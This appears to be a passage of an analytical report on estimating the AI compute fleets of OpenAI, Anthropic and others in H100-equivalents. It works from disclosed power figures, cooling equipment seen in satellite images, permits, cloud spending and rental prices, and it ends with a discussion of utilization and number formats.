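| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| IT power or facility power? | × 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own total | × 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.20 |
| IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441 to 2,291 MW |
| Delay between a chip's sale and its use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| Non-server equipment | 1.14 | 1.00 to 1.35 |
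| OpenAI's fleet | 1.74M H100e | 1.25M to 2.19M H100e |

Rounding adds little error to the power figure. OpenAI appears to round to the nearest 0.1 GW, so the true figure could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. Epoch AI assumes small differences are more likely than large ones, which gives an error of less than 2% either way. The same rounding would matter far more for the 2023 figure, because 50 MW is a quarter of that total.

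The model allows for two meanings of "1.9 GW". In 90% of its random draws, it treats the figure as IT power, give or take about 5%. In the other 10%, it treats the figure as facility power and divides by a PUE between 1.1 and 1.7. Epoch AI favors IT power because technology companies usually quote it and because the other reading gives a fleet of just over 1 million H100e, which it considers surprisingly low. Rejecting an input because its result looks wrong is a little circular, but Epoch AI's separate model based on OpenAI's spending provides an independent check, with an estimate of 1.64 million H100e.

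Because of this small chance of a large error, the final interval extends further below the median than above it. If OpenAI did mean facility power, its fleet was probably around 1.3 million H100e, near the bottom of the interval.

The factor for the accuracy of OpenAI's own total ranges from 0.9 to 1.2, a slight upward lean that Epoch AI does little to explain. The factor raises the median by about 4%, which offsets the other adjustments and leaves the modeled IT power a little above the disclosed figure.

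To convert IT power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the mix of OpenAI's new chips matched Nvidia's sales. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for years. The model therefore keeps the 2023 chip mix for the 200 MW that OpenAI had at the end of that year. For the 400 MW and 1,300 MW added in the next two years, it uses the mixes Nvidia was selling at the time, excluding chips made for China. It divides each year's added power among chip types in proportion to the power each type's sales would need. If Nvidia sold 1 million chips that need 1,500 W each and 1 million that need 1,000 W each, the model would give the 1,500 W chips 60% of the added power.

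By the end of 2025, this gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. Together, these 2.48 chips need about 4,240 W of IT power and provide 4.01 H100e, or 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,950 MW would support about 681,000 Hoppers and 460,000 Blackwells, or 1.84 million H100e. The full model, which also includes older and less efficient A100s, gives about 892 H100e per megawatt.

The delay between a chip's sale and its use matters because Nvidia was changing chip generations. A delay of two quarters would mean that OpenAI's 2025 additions contained more Hoppers and fewer H100e. According to Epoch AI, uncertainty about the delay by itself moves the H100e per megawatt to between 0.83 and 1.16 times the central value. For comparison, 1,950 MW would amount to 1.34 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 2.36 million if they were all GB200s.

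The assumption that OpenAI buys the same mix of chips as other customers is reasonable for a large customer with several suppliers, but nobody outside the company has checked it. If OpenAI got Blackwells earlier than the average customer, the estimate is too low. The model also assumes that chips from AMD, Amazon and Broadcom were not a significant part of OpenAI's fleet in 2025. That assumption is harder to defend for 2026, when OpenAI began receiving custom chips from Broadcom.

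### Anthropic at the end of 2025

The estimate for Anthropic starts from the memo that OpenAI sent its investors in April 2026, which put 2025 capacity at 1.4 GW for Anthropic and 1.9 GW for OpenAI. Tae Kim reviewed the memo in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, and Quartz (2026) repeated the two figures from reports by Bloomberg and CNBC. All this coverage relies on the same memo, so it provides no independent evidence for the 1.4 GW figure.

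OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that it was ahead, so it had a reason to choose a low figure for Anthropic. It may also have known more than outsiders do, since the two companies deal with some of the same cloud providers. Epoch AI allows for both possibilities with an interval of 1.0 to 1.9 GW and a median of 1.38 GW. It set the low end partly to cover the chance that the memo's 1.4 GW meant facility power, which at a PUE of 1.4 would leave 1.0 GW for IT equipment. OpenAI presumably used the same definition for its own 1.9 GW, so if the memo meant facility power, reading the figures as IT power would overstate both fleets.

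Anthropic's chips come from three designers. Besides Nvidia's, it rents Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, so Nvidia's sales mix can't stand in for the whole fleet. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's chips and Google's provide about the same computing power per megawatt, and it treats them as one group at 977 H100e per megawatt. Trainium2 manages only 754. The model therefore needs to know what share of Anthropic's power went to Trainium2, which Epoch AI puts at 52%, with an interval of 35% to 70%:

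*H100e per MW = 0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 = 865*

The 1.01 is a small adjustment for uncertainty about Trainium2's power needs, which Amazon hasn't published. Multiplying 865 H100e per MW by 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

The Trainium2 share is better supported by evidence than the total. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana had over 600 MW of IT power and about 700,000 Trainium2 chips in late 2025. A campus in Mississippi, with another 200,000 H100e, probably also served Anthropic. Together they suggest 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of 871 W each, a million would need 871 MW, or 63% of the 1,377 MW in the model. That share is above the median but inside the interval. Anthropic was still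 adding Trainium2 capacity in early 2026, so the Trainium2 share at the end of 2025 was probably lower.

The share has little effect on the result. When Epoch AI raised it from 20% to 80%, the median fell by 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. Most of the error comes from the memo's power figure, which is uncertain by a factor of nearly 1.4 either way, while the number of H100e per megawatt is uncertain by a factor of less than 1.2. The Amazon campuses alone account for about half of the estimated fleet, which limits how much the memo could have overstated Anthropic's power, but they don't show how many other chips Anthropic had.

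The memo projected that Anthropic would reach 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026, but in October 2026 Parekh cited a projection of 5 GW from Measured AI, a newsletter about data center construction. The same source gives 1.4 GW for 2025, which may repeat the memo's figure.

### One gigawatt figure, several meanings

With everything else fixed, estimates of OpenAI's fleet can differ by almost a factor of three depending on how "gigawatt" is defined. The table converts 1.9 GW at 892 H100e per megawatt of IT power, without Epoch AI's other adjustments.

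| What 1.9 GW might mean | IT power at the end of 2025 | Fleet (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| IT power at year-end | 1,900 MW | 1.70M |
| Facility power at year-end, peak PUE 1.2 | 1,583 MW | 1.41M |
| Facility power at year-end, peak PUE 1.4 | 1,357 MW | 1.21M |
| Facility power at year-end, peak PUE 1.7 | 1,118 MW | 1.00M |
| IT power averaged over 2025 | about 3,200 MW | 2.9M |

The last row assumes that capacity grew steadily through the year at the rate the annual figures imply. This reading is unlikely, because Friar listed the power figures beside annualized recurring revenue, which describes a company's rate of income at one point in time, and because 2.9 million H100e is above the top of the spending model's 90% interval. The facility-power readings are harder to dismiss.

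SpaceX reported a "nameplate compute capacity" of 1.0 GW at its two Colossus sites on March 31, 2026. By the figures above, the chips Epoch AI counted at the two sites would need about 830 MW of IT power, including those in the second phase of Colossus 2, which came into use around that date. The other 170 MW could be cooling, if SpaceX's figure is for facility power. It could also be switches and other equipment, since an overhead of 1.35 instead of 1.14 would bring the total to about 980 MW. Or Epoch AI may have missed some chips.

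Other gigawatt figures describe chips that don't exist yet. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company had already passed its target of "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. That figure is more than five times the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, because it includes contracts and plans. Treating it as running capacity would overestimate the fleet by a larger factor than any technical error discussed in this section.

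Analysts' methods can also differ in ways that are easy to miss. Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters calculates the power an H100 needs as 700 W × 1.82 × 1.14, or about 1,450 W. The newer method gives 1,275 W × 1.14 × 1.4, or about 2,035 W. Both figures describe peak facility power, but the newer one is 1.4 times the older one.

Both formulas use about the same server power per chip, since 700 W × 1.82 is about 1,275 W. Both also contain the number 1.14, but that is a coincidence. In the older formula, it is a PUE, the average for specialized AI data centers in 2023 according to a US government-funded report. In the newer formula, it is the allowance for equipment outside the servers, which the older formula leaves out. Including that equipment raises the estimate of power per chip by a factor of 1.14, and using a peak PUE of 1.4 instead of an average PUE of 1.14 raises it by another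 factor of 1.23.

The newer method is better for questions about capacity, because the older one combines the server's peak power with the building's average overhead. The gap between the two methods also depends on the operator. With the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers, the newer method gives 1,744 W per H100, only 20% above the older figure. For a site with 1 GW of facility power and a peak PUE of 1.4, the older figure gives 689,000 H100s and the newer method gives 491,000.

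### Rated and measured power

All these conversions use rated power, the most that the manufacturer expects a server to need, but servers in use draw less. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combines measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data from a cloud company. All the data came from servers with eight H100s and a rated power of 10.2 kW.

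| What the server was doing | Average power | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 kW | 18% |
| Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.6 kW | 45% |
| Training an image classifier in large batches | 5.8 kW | 56% |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model with 63 other servers | 5.9 kW | 58% |
| Training a 175-billion-parameter language model with 63 other servers | 7.7 kW | 75% |
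| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model alone | 7.8 kW | 76% |
| Stress test | 8.4 kW | 82% |

Even the stress test, which pushed the processors as hard as possible, left the server 18% below its rating. The fine-tuning run across 64 servers lasted only about two minutes, so it is a poor guide to long jobs. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates of training power based on the rated figure were wrong by 27–37% on average, while their model, which accounts for the amount of computation, was wrong by about 11%.

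H100 chips can draw nearly their full rated power. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured an average peak of 696 W under stress, against a rating of 700 W, and 72.5 W when idle. At full power, a server's eight chips account for about 5.6 kW of its 10.2 kW rating, which leaves 4.6 kW for everything else. If the chips drew 5.6 kW in the Brookhaven stress test, the other components drew about 2.8 kW. Most of the gap between the server's rating and its measured draw would then come from the CPUs, memory and fans.

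Power also changes quickly within a job. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image generator on 64 H100s, the combined draw of the chips and processors swung between about 12 and 48 kW. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes a whole site's training load as fairly steady from hour to hour, with accelerator utilization often near 80%, but able to drop to 20–25% of full power within seconds when a job pauses. Inference load rises and falls with the number of users over the day and the week.

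Inference also leaves more power unused than training does. Vercellino and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which training peaks came within about 3% of the available power, while inference left about 21% free. The 3% describes moments when all the chips peak together, whereas the 24% gap that Newkirk and colleagues found describes averages over a whole run, so the two figures are compatible.

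An analyst should still use rated power to convert a capacity figure. According to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), operators typically contract with utilities for the maximum power their equipment could theoretically draw, and they size the electrical system to match. They must supply the peak even if the average is much lower.

Some operators may take more risk. One that planned for the stress test's 8.4 kW rather than the rated 10.2 kW could fit 21% more H100 servers into the same capacity. For inference, work cited by Vercellino and colleagues describes a control system that lets a cluster hold about 30% more servers and slows them down on the rare occasions when they would exceed the power limit. Converting such a developer's power capacity into chips would miss the extra chips. This error matters for checking declarations, and the upper ends of Epoch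 AI's intervals cover only part of it.

A site's metered electricity use has to be converted into chips differently from its power capacity. Capacity limits how many chips the site could run at once, whereas metered use depends on both the number of chips and what they were doing.

If a site with 100 MW of IT power uses all of its 68,800 H100s to train a large language model at 76% of rated power, its computing equipment draws about 76 MW. Dividing that by the rated 1,454 W per chip gives about 52,000 chips, which misses about a quarter of the fleet. If half the servers train and half sit idle, the equipment draws about 47 MW, the same as at a site with only 42,000 H100s that are all training.

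The reading sets a minimum on the amount of equipment, since a site that draws 76 MW must have enough to use that much power. Over longer periods, it can also show how heavily a known number of chips was used. But the reading combines the power used by different jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind a single meter as one main training run plus many smaller training and fine-tuning runs. When inference with the same share of peak power replaces the main run, the average draw falls even though the number of chips stays the same.

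Metered annual energy also requires the average PUE, whereas capacity figures require the peak PUE. For a Google site with an average of 1.09 and an assumed peak of 1.2, the two differ by 10%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what the chips were doing.

### Estimates from cooling equipment and permits

Even when a company discloses nothing about a site, satellite images can show how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip becomes heat, and large AI data centers need so much cooling that the equipment usually stands outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that this equipment makes such sites easy to find and measure.

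Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and fans, and measures their size. A statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products then gives the cooling capacity of each unit:

*IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lights. Multiplying the resulting IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power.

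At a Google data center in Omaha, for example, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the industry's usual rule.

Few sites allow such a direct test. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch AI has found smaller errors: both estimates it could compare with a known cooling capacity were almost exactly right, and the others were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers adjusted it using the same reference data after finding larger errors.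 Some of the reference values are also estimates.

Epoch AI's additional analysis estimates IT power to within a factor of 1.4 80% of the time. For 90% coverage, which the other intervals in this section use, the factor is about 1.5 if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. That is good for a method that needs no cooperation from the company, but less accurate than a disclosed power figure whose meaning is clear.

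The larger risk is misidentifying the cooling equipment. When Epoch AI applied its model for cooling towers to a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which the researchers recognized as far too much for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. A 1.5-fold error at an ordinary site might have gone unnoticed. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

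Companies need permits to build data centers, and these can help analysts estimate a site's power. Most data centers have diesel generators for backup, and their air quality permits usually list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, so the total capacity is a useful check on facility power. Sometimes they install much less, which Epoch AI reports is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. An analyst who relied on generators alone would underestimate the power of these sites, which matter most. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

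Images are a better guide than permits to what a company has already built, because permits only describe what it intends to build. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, for instance, so an analyst working only from the plans would have expected that capacity too soon. Permits are more useful for buildings that don't exist yet, since they have no cooling equipment to see.

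For OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, including direct reports and its own cooling and chip models. Their figures for facility power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. The highest figure was 1.37 times the lowest, even though Abilene is one of the best-documented AI sites in the world. Agreement among the sources is weaker evidence where they share an assumption about PUE or chip type.

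A site's estimated power doesn't show which chips it uses. When Epoch AI doesn't know the chip model, it infers one from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. This reintroduces some of the uncertainty in estimates based on chip sales. It could also be circular, because some of Epoch AI's ownership estimates use its data center estimates. To avoid this, Epoch AI infers chip types only from ownership data that doesn't depend on its data center estimates.

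Adding up sites can't yet replace a developer's disclosure either. Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with an interval of 30% to 79%. That is much higher coverage than the older cluster dataset had, but sites below about 100 MW are still easy to miss. Images also don't show who uses the chips. For example, SpaceX could rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic without adding any cooling equipment that would appear in them.

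## Converting spending into chip-hours

A rental deal may leave no visible trace at a data center, but it adds to the renter's costs. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. A developer that rents its chips pays for all of them, including those at sites analysts haven't found, so its total compute bill can cover more chips than any list of known data centers. But converting the bill into chips requires a rental price, and in 2026 prices varied widely with the date and length of the contract.

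*Fleet = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)*

At $1.95 an hour, one H100e costs about $17,000 a year to rent around the clock. Idle chips count too, because the developer usually pays for them.

Dividing a year's spending by the price per chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours. At $1.95 per chip-hour, the $2.5 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent in 2024 bought 1.28 billion chip-hours, or an average fleet of about 146,000 H100e. The year-end fleet was larger because Anthropic's spending was growing quickly.

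### Anthropic and OpenAI

Epoch AI had no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it used cloud spending reported by The Information, a technology news outlet.

| Step | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 2024 | $2.50B | $2.07B to $2.99B |
| Spending in 2025 | $6.78B | $5.66B to $8.18B |
| Growth during 2025, relative to average growth from 2024 to 2025 | × 1.16 | 0.90 to 1.51 |
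| Spending rate at the end of 2024 | $3.58B a year | $2.73B to $4.47B |
| Price per H100e-hour | $1.95 | $1.51 to $2.52 |
| Anthropic's fleet | 209,000 H100e | 145,000 to 298,000 |

The spending rate and the price are each uncertain by a factor of about 1.3 either way, so they contribute about equally to the final error, which is a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI allows for an error of about 20% in each year's reported spending and assumes that the two years' errors are partly correlated, presumably because a definition that inflated one year's figure would probably inflate the other's.

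For OpenAI, the spending inputs are $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. They give an estimate of 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024, with an interval of 297,000 to 773,000. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e, with a proportionally narrower interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million, or a factor of about 1.45 either way. Epoch AI bases its main estimate on OpenAI's disclosed power instead, because that conversion needs fewer assumptions.

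### From a year's total to a year-end rate

Anthropic spent 2.7 times as much in 2025 as in 2024. If its spending grew at a steady percentage rate, the rate at the end of 2024 follows from that year's total, T, and the yearly growth factor, G:

*Year-end rate = T × ln(G) ÷ (1 − 1/G)*

This gives about $4.0 billion a year, or 1.6 times the 2024 total. Using the 2024 total as the year-end rate would underestimate the fleet by more than a third.

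Growth may not have been steady. At one extreme, Anthropic could have spent at a constant rate of $2.5 billion a year throughout 2024, then jumped to a higher rate on January 1. Epoch AI considers rates from $2.5 billion to $5 billion plausible for the end of 2024. Its model assumes that spending probably grew a little faster during 2025 than the average, so it must have started the year lower. That assumption reduces the rate at the end of 2024 from $4.0 billion to about $3.6 billion.

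OpenAI's spending rate at the end of 2025 is harder to estimate because 2026 has no full-year total yet. If spending kept growing at the pace between the company's two known totals, the rate was about $24 billion a year. But Epoch AI cites testimony in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Interpolating between the 2025 total and that plan gives a rate of $27 billion a year, which would mean 11% more chips at the same price.

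Quarterly accounts make this error much smaller. If spending quadruples every year, the annual rate of spending at year-end is 1.85 times the year's total but only 1.18 times the last quarter's annualized spending.

### What counts as compute spending

Anthropic's $6.8 billion for 2025 matches the sum of two figures in Epoch AI's breakdown of its costs. The first is a reported $4.1 billion for training models. The second is $2.7 billion for running models for customers, which Epoch AI inferred from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion by attributing the remaining 60% to this use. The true compute cost may be lower, because the cost of serving customers can also include items such as payment processing and support staff. The revenue figure was also an "optimistic" projection from December 2025.

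A cloud bill includes charges for things other than AI chips, such as storage. Epoch AI allows for these charges in its price range instead of subtracting them, since they raise the effective price of each chip-hour.

The timing of payments can cause a larger error. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that recent customers of IREN, a data center company, prepaid 45–55% of the cost of their chips. If a leaked spending figure counts cash paid, it may include payments for chips that haven't started running.

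SpaceX's accounts combine cloud rental with other infrastructure costs, so the rental bill has to be estimated. The combined costs rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but Epoch AI thinks much of the increase was probably depreciation on equipment other than GPUs. It considers a rental bill of $1–2 billion a year plausible, which would pay for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e running all year at $2 an hour each.

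A developer can also pay for chips that someone else uses. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes brokers' accounts of startups that may have committed to more servers than they needed. An analyst should subtract sublet chips from the fleet, but may not be able to identify them from total compute spending.

### Models served through partner clouds

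The formula counts only the chips a developer pays for, so it includes those that partner clouds use to run Anthropic's models but not those Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's. Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales through partner clouds as its own and then gives the cloud company a share, whereas before 2026 Microsoft gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue from its sales of OpenAI's models.

Epoch AI estimates that partner-cloud chips made up about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. It starts from the $360 million that Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners that year, about half its gross margin on sales through them. If the margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners received 20–40% of the revenue, so those sales totaled $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion.

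Epoch AI chose roughly $1 billion, near the low end, which is a little surprising because the reported overall margin of 40% suggests $1.8 billion. At that level, partner clouds would have used about 16% of Anthropic's compute.

Epoch AI also notes that a developer may lack operational control over these chips and be unable to switch them to research. Counting them would then overstate the capacity available for an undeclared training run.

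### The price of a chip-hour

In 2023, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour. The price fell to just above $2 during 2024. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic paid slightly less, because it had multi-year discounts and used cheaper chips from Google and Amazon.

By August 2025, surveys by SemiAnalysis put three-year contracts at $1.30 an hour for an H100, $1.60 for an H200 and $3.30 for a GB200. After adjusting for each chip's computing power, these prices ranged from $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour.

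In a 2026 contract, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or $11.46 per GPU-hour. If the GPUs are Blackwells, they provide about 280,000 H100e, and the price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the 2025 level.

Market prices from late 2026 suggest that Google's rate wasn't unusual. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) gives September prices from Ornn, a platform for trading computing capacity. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) covers mid-October, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers late November. The H200 price comes from Parekh. The last column of the table counts each Blackwell as 2.53 H100e and rounds to the nearest 10 cents.

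| Chip and type of price | Date | Per chip-hour | Per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, three-year contract | August 2025 | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| GB200, three-year contract | August 2025 | $3.30 | $1.30 |
| H100, Ornn | September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | $3.30 |
| B200, Ornn | September 7, 2026 | $6.75 | $2.70 |
| H100, completed rentals | October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | $2.70 |
| H100, advertised rates | October 12–18, 2026 | $3.53 | $3.50 |
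| H200, market rate | Late November 2026 | $6.53 | $6.50 |
| B200, implied rental price | November 28, 2026 | $9.52 | $3.80 |
| B300, implied rental price | November 28, 2026 | $10.85 | $4.30 |
| Blackwell (presumed), SpaceX's contract with Google | From October 2026 | $11.46 | $4.50 |

The two H100 prices from mid-October differ by a factor of 1.3. Prices from completed rentals better reflect what customers pay, but most of those rentals are probably much smaller than a big developer's contracts. Prices also change quickly. Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in the month before September 7.

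H100e is an imperfect unit for prices. The H200, for example, has the same rated speed as the H100 but more memory, and in late November it cost more than twice what an H100 had cost in October. An analyst therefore needs to know which chips a developer rented and when.

Contract length explains much of the gap between 2025 and 2026 prices. SpaceX's contract with Google runs to 2029, but after an initial period either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors collected prices per megawatt for several lengths of commitment. The last column below converts them, assuming the megawatts are IT power and the chips are GB200s at 2,090 W each.

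| How long the customer commits | Price per megawatt-year | Per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months (CoreWeave) | About $40M | $3.80 |
| 3 years (IREN) | Over $20M | Over $1.90 |
| 5 years (IREN and Nscale) | $9.7M to $18.7M | $0.90 to $1.80 |

These figures allow a rough split of the gap between a market-wide price increase and the effect of a shorter commitment. IREN's three-year price of over $1.90 is about 1.45 times the three-year GB200 price from the 2025 survey, and Google's $4.50 is about 2.4 times IREN's price. IREN was also discussing new contracts at around $25 million per megawatt-year, or $2.40 per H100e-hour. With that price, the market-wide increase accounts for a factor of 1.8 and the shorter commitment for 1.9.

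Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the contracts differ not only in length but also in signing date, chip type and the customer's credit. CoreWeave doesn't disclose how it measures its megawatts, and it renewed some old A100s for three years at a typical one-year price. Longer contracts probably do get lower prices, but these figures are too inconsistent to give a reliable estimate of the discount for each extra year.

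SpaceX's prices for Anthropic and Google may differ much less per H100-equivalent (H100e) than per GPU. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays $5.27 per GPU-hour, less than half of Google's rate for the same 90-day exit. That rate implies about 325,000 GPUs, but Colossus 1 has only 230,000, most of them older Hoppers. If the other 95,000 are Blackwells, Anthropic gets roughly 516,000 H100e at about $3.30 per H100e-hour, and Google's price is 1.4 times as high.

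The short-term market had begun to cool by the end of November. According to Parekh, SpaceX cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, and Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s. Analysts can't track such changes through the prices developers charge for their models. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that those prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose.

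### Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026

According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would pay for about 3 million H100e; at $4.50, about 1 million. Some customer was paying each of these prices, so two analysts with the same accounts could disagree by 2 million H100e because they chose different ones.

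Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing narrows this gap. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the filing's statement that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute was under short-term commitments, and that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. So roughly half the spending was at the higher price and half at the lower one.

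If the short-term half of Anthropic's compute spending bought chips at $4.50 per H100e-hour and the other half at $1.50, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100e on short-term contracts and 1.5 million on long-term ones, for a total of 2 million. Dividing the whole bill by the simple average of the two prices, $3.00, would give only 1.5 million. The actual average price is $2.25 per H100e-hour, because the lower-priced half of the spending buys three times as many chip-hours.

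Prices of $3.30 and $1.20 would raise the total to 2.6 million H100e, while $5.00 and $2.40 would lower it to 1.4 million. The highest estimate is a little under twice the lowest, compared with three times when the analyst must use one price for the whole bill. The lower short-term price may be more accurate. If Anthropic counts its SpaceX contract as short-term, which the 90-day exit suggests, that contract accounts for up to $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion.

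All these figures are for the average fleet over the quarter. If Anthropic's spending was quadrupling every year and prices hadn't changed, its fleet at the end of September was perhaps 18% larger than that average.

### What securities filings leave open

Analysts relied on leaks for Anthropic's costs until the company's filing gave them official figures, though the third-quarter accounts are unaudited. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the quarter, which sets an upper limit on any estimate of the compute costs they include. Knowing how much of the compute was bought on short-term contracts is even more useful, because it reduces the error in the estimated price per chip-hour.

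The filing also discloses about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo describes these as spread over about two decades, so they are a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic has now. Even smaller commitments can far exceed current use. Meta's 2025 deal with CoreWeave averages $2.3 billion a year, but Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was paying at an annual rate of at most $800 million in early 2026.

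A rental price fits even worse when a developer or its parent owns the hardware or leases it directly. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own TPUs cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour, because Google doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Anthropic is now building its own infrastructure, with separate contracts for the chips and the buildings.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a five-year lease on more than 1 GW of TPU systems, which investors are funding with $34.5 billion of debt. Under a separate lease, Anthropic will rent the data center space from Fluidstack.

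Repaying the whole debt over five years at about 6% interest would require lease payments of $8.2 billion a year. At the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Google's TPUs, one gigawatt of IT power would support about 1 million H100e. The equipment would then cost about $0.90 per H100e-hour, before rent and electricity. An analyst who instead divided the lease payments by a cloud price of $1.50 per H100e-hour would estimate only about 620,000 H100e.

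## Converting available chips into computation done

Epoch AI's fleet estimates stop at the number of chips a developer could run. An analyst who wants to know how much computation those chips did has to multiply five numbers:

*Operations = chips × hours × occupancy × MFU × rated speed*

Occupancy is the share of chip-hours with a job running, and model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' rated speed that the job achieves. MFU counts only the operations the model's arithmetic requires. Rated speed depends on the number format, so MFU and rated speed must use the same format.

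An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At 40% MFU, it does 989 trillion × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. The earlier figure of about 32,500 H100s for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days uses this rate and assumes that the chips never stop. Analysts often assume 40% MFU, as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does, but some recent measurements are far lower.

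People use "utilization" to mean three different things. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s for a day, or 24,000 chip-hours. A cloud company might call the chips 100% utilized because the developer is paying for all of them. Jobs run during 20,400 of the chip-hours, so occupancy is 85%. If the jobs reach 35% MFU, chips working at full rated speed could have done the same arithmetic in 7,140 chip-hours, about 30% of the hours rented.

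### Number formats and rated speed

Nvidia's specifications can cause a twofold error. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that Nvidia's page for its Blackwell servers lists "sparse" speeds for 8-bit and 16-bit operations. A chip reaches these speeds only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a fixed pattern, which lets it skip them. The ordinary "dense" speed, which Epoch AI uses for H100e, is half as high. Dividing a measured speed by the sparse figure therefore gives an MFU half the true value.

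Sources can differ even on a chip's dense throughput. Epoch AI counts each chip in a GB300, the later Blackwell system, as about 2.53 H100e, which implies about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Reflection AI, a startup that releases its models' weights, uses 2,250 trillion for its GB300s. An MFU of 21% calculated with Reflection AI's figure would be 19% with Epoch AI's.

The usual rule that halving the length of the number format doubles the speed also fails for the GB300. According to the specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a GB300 can do about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed, while a GB200 can do 10,000 trillion, twice its 8-bit speed. The two chips count as the same number of H100e, but the GB300 is 1.5 times as fast for work limited by 4-bit arithmetic.

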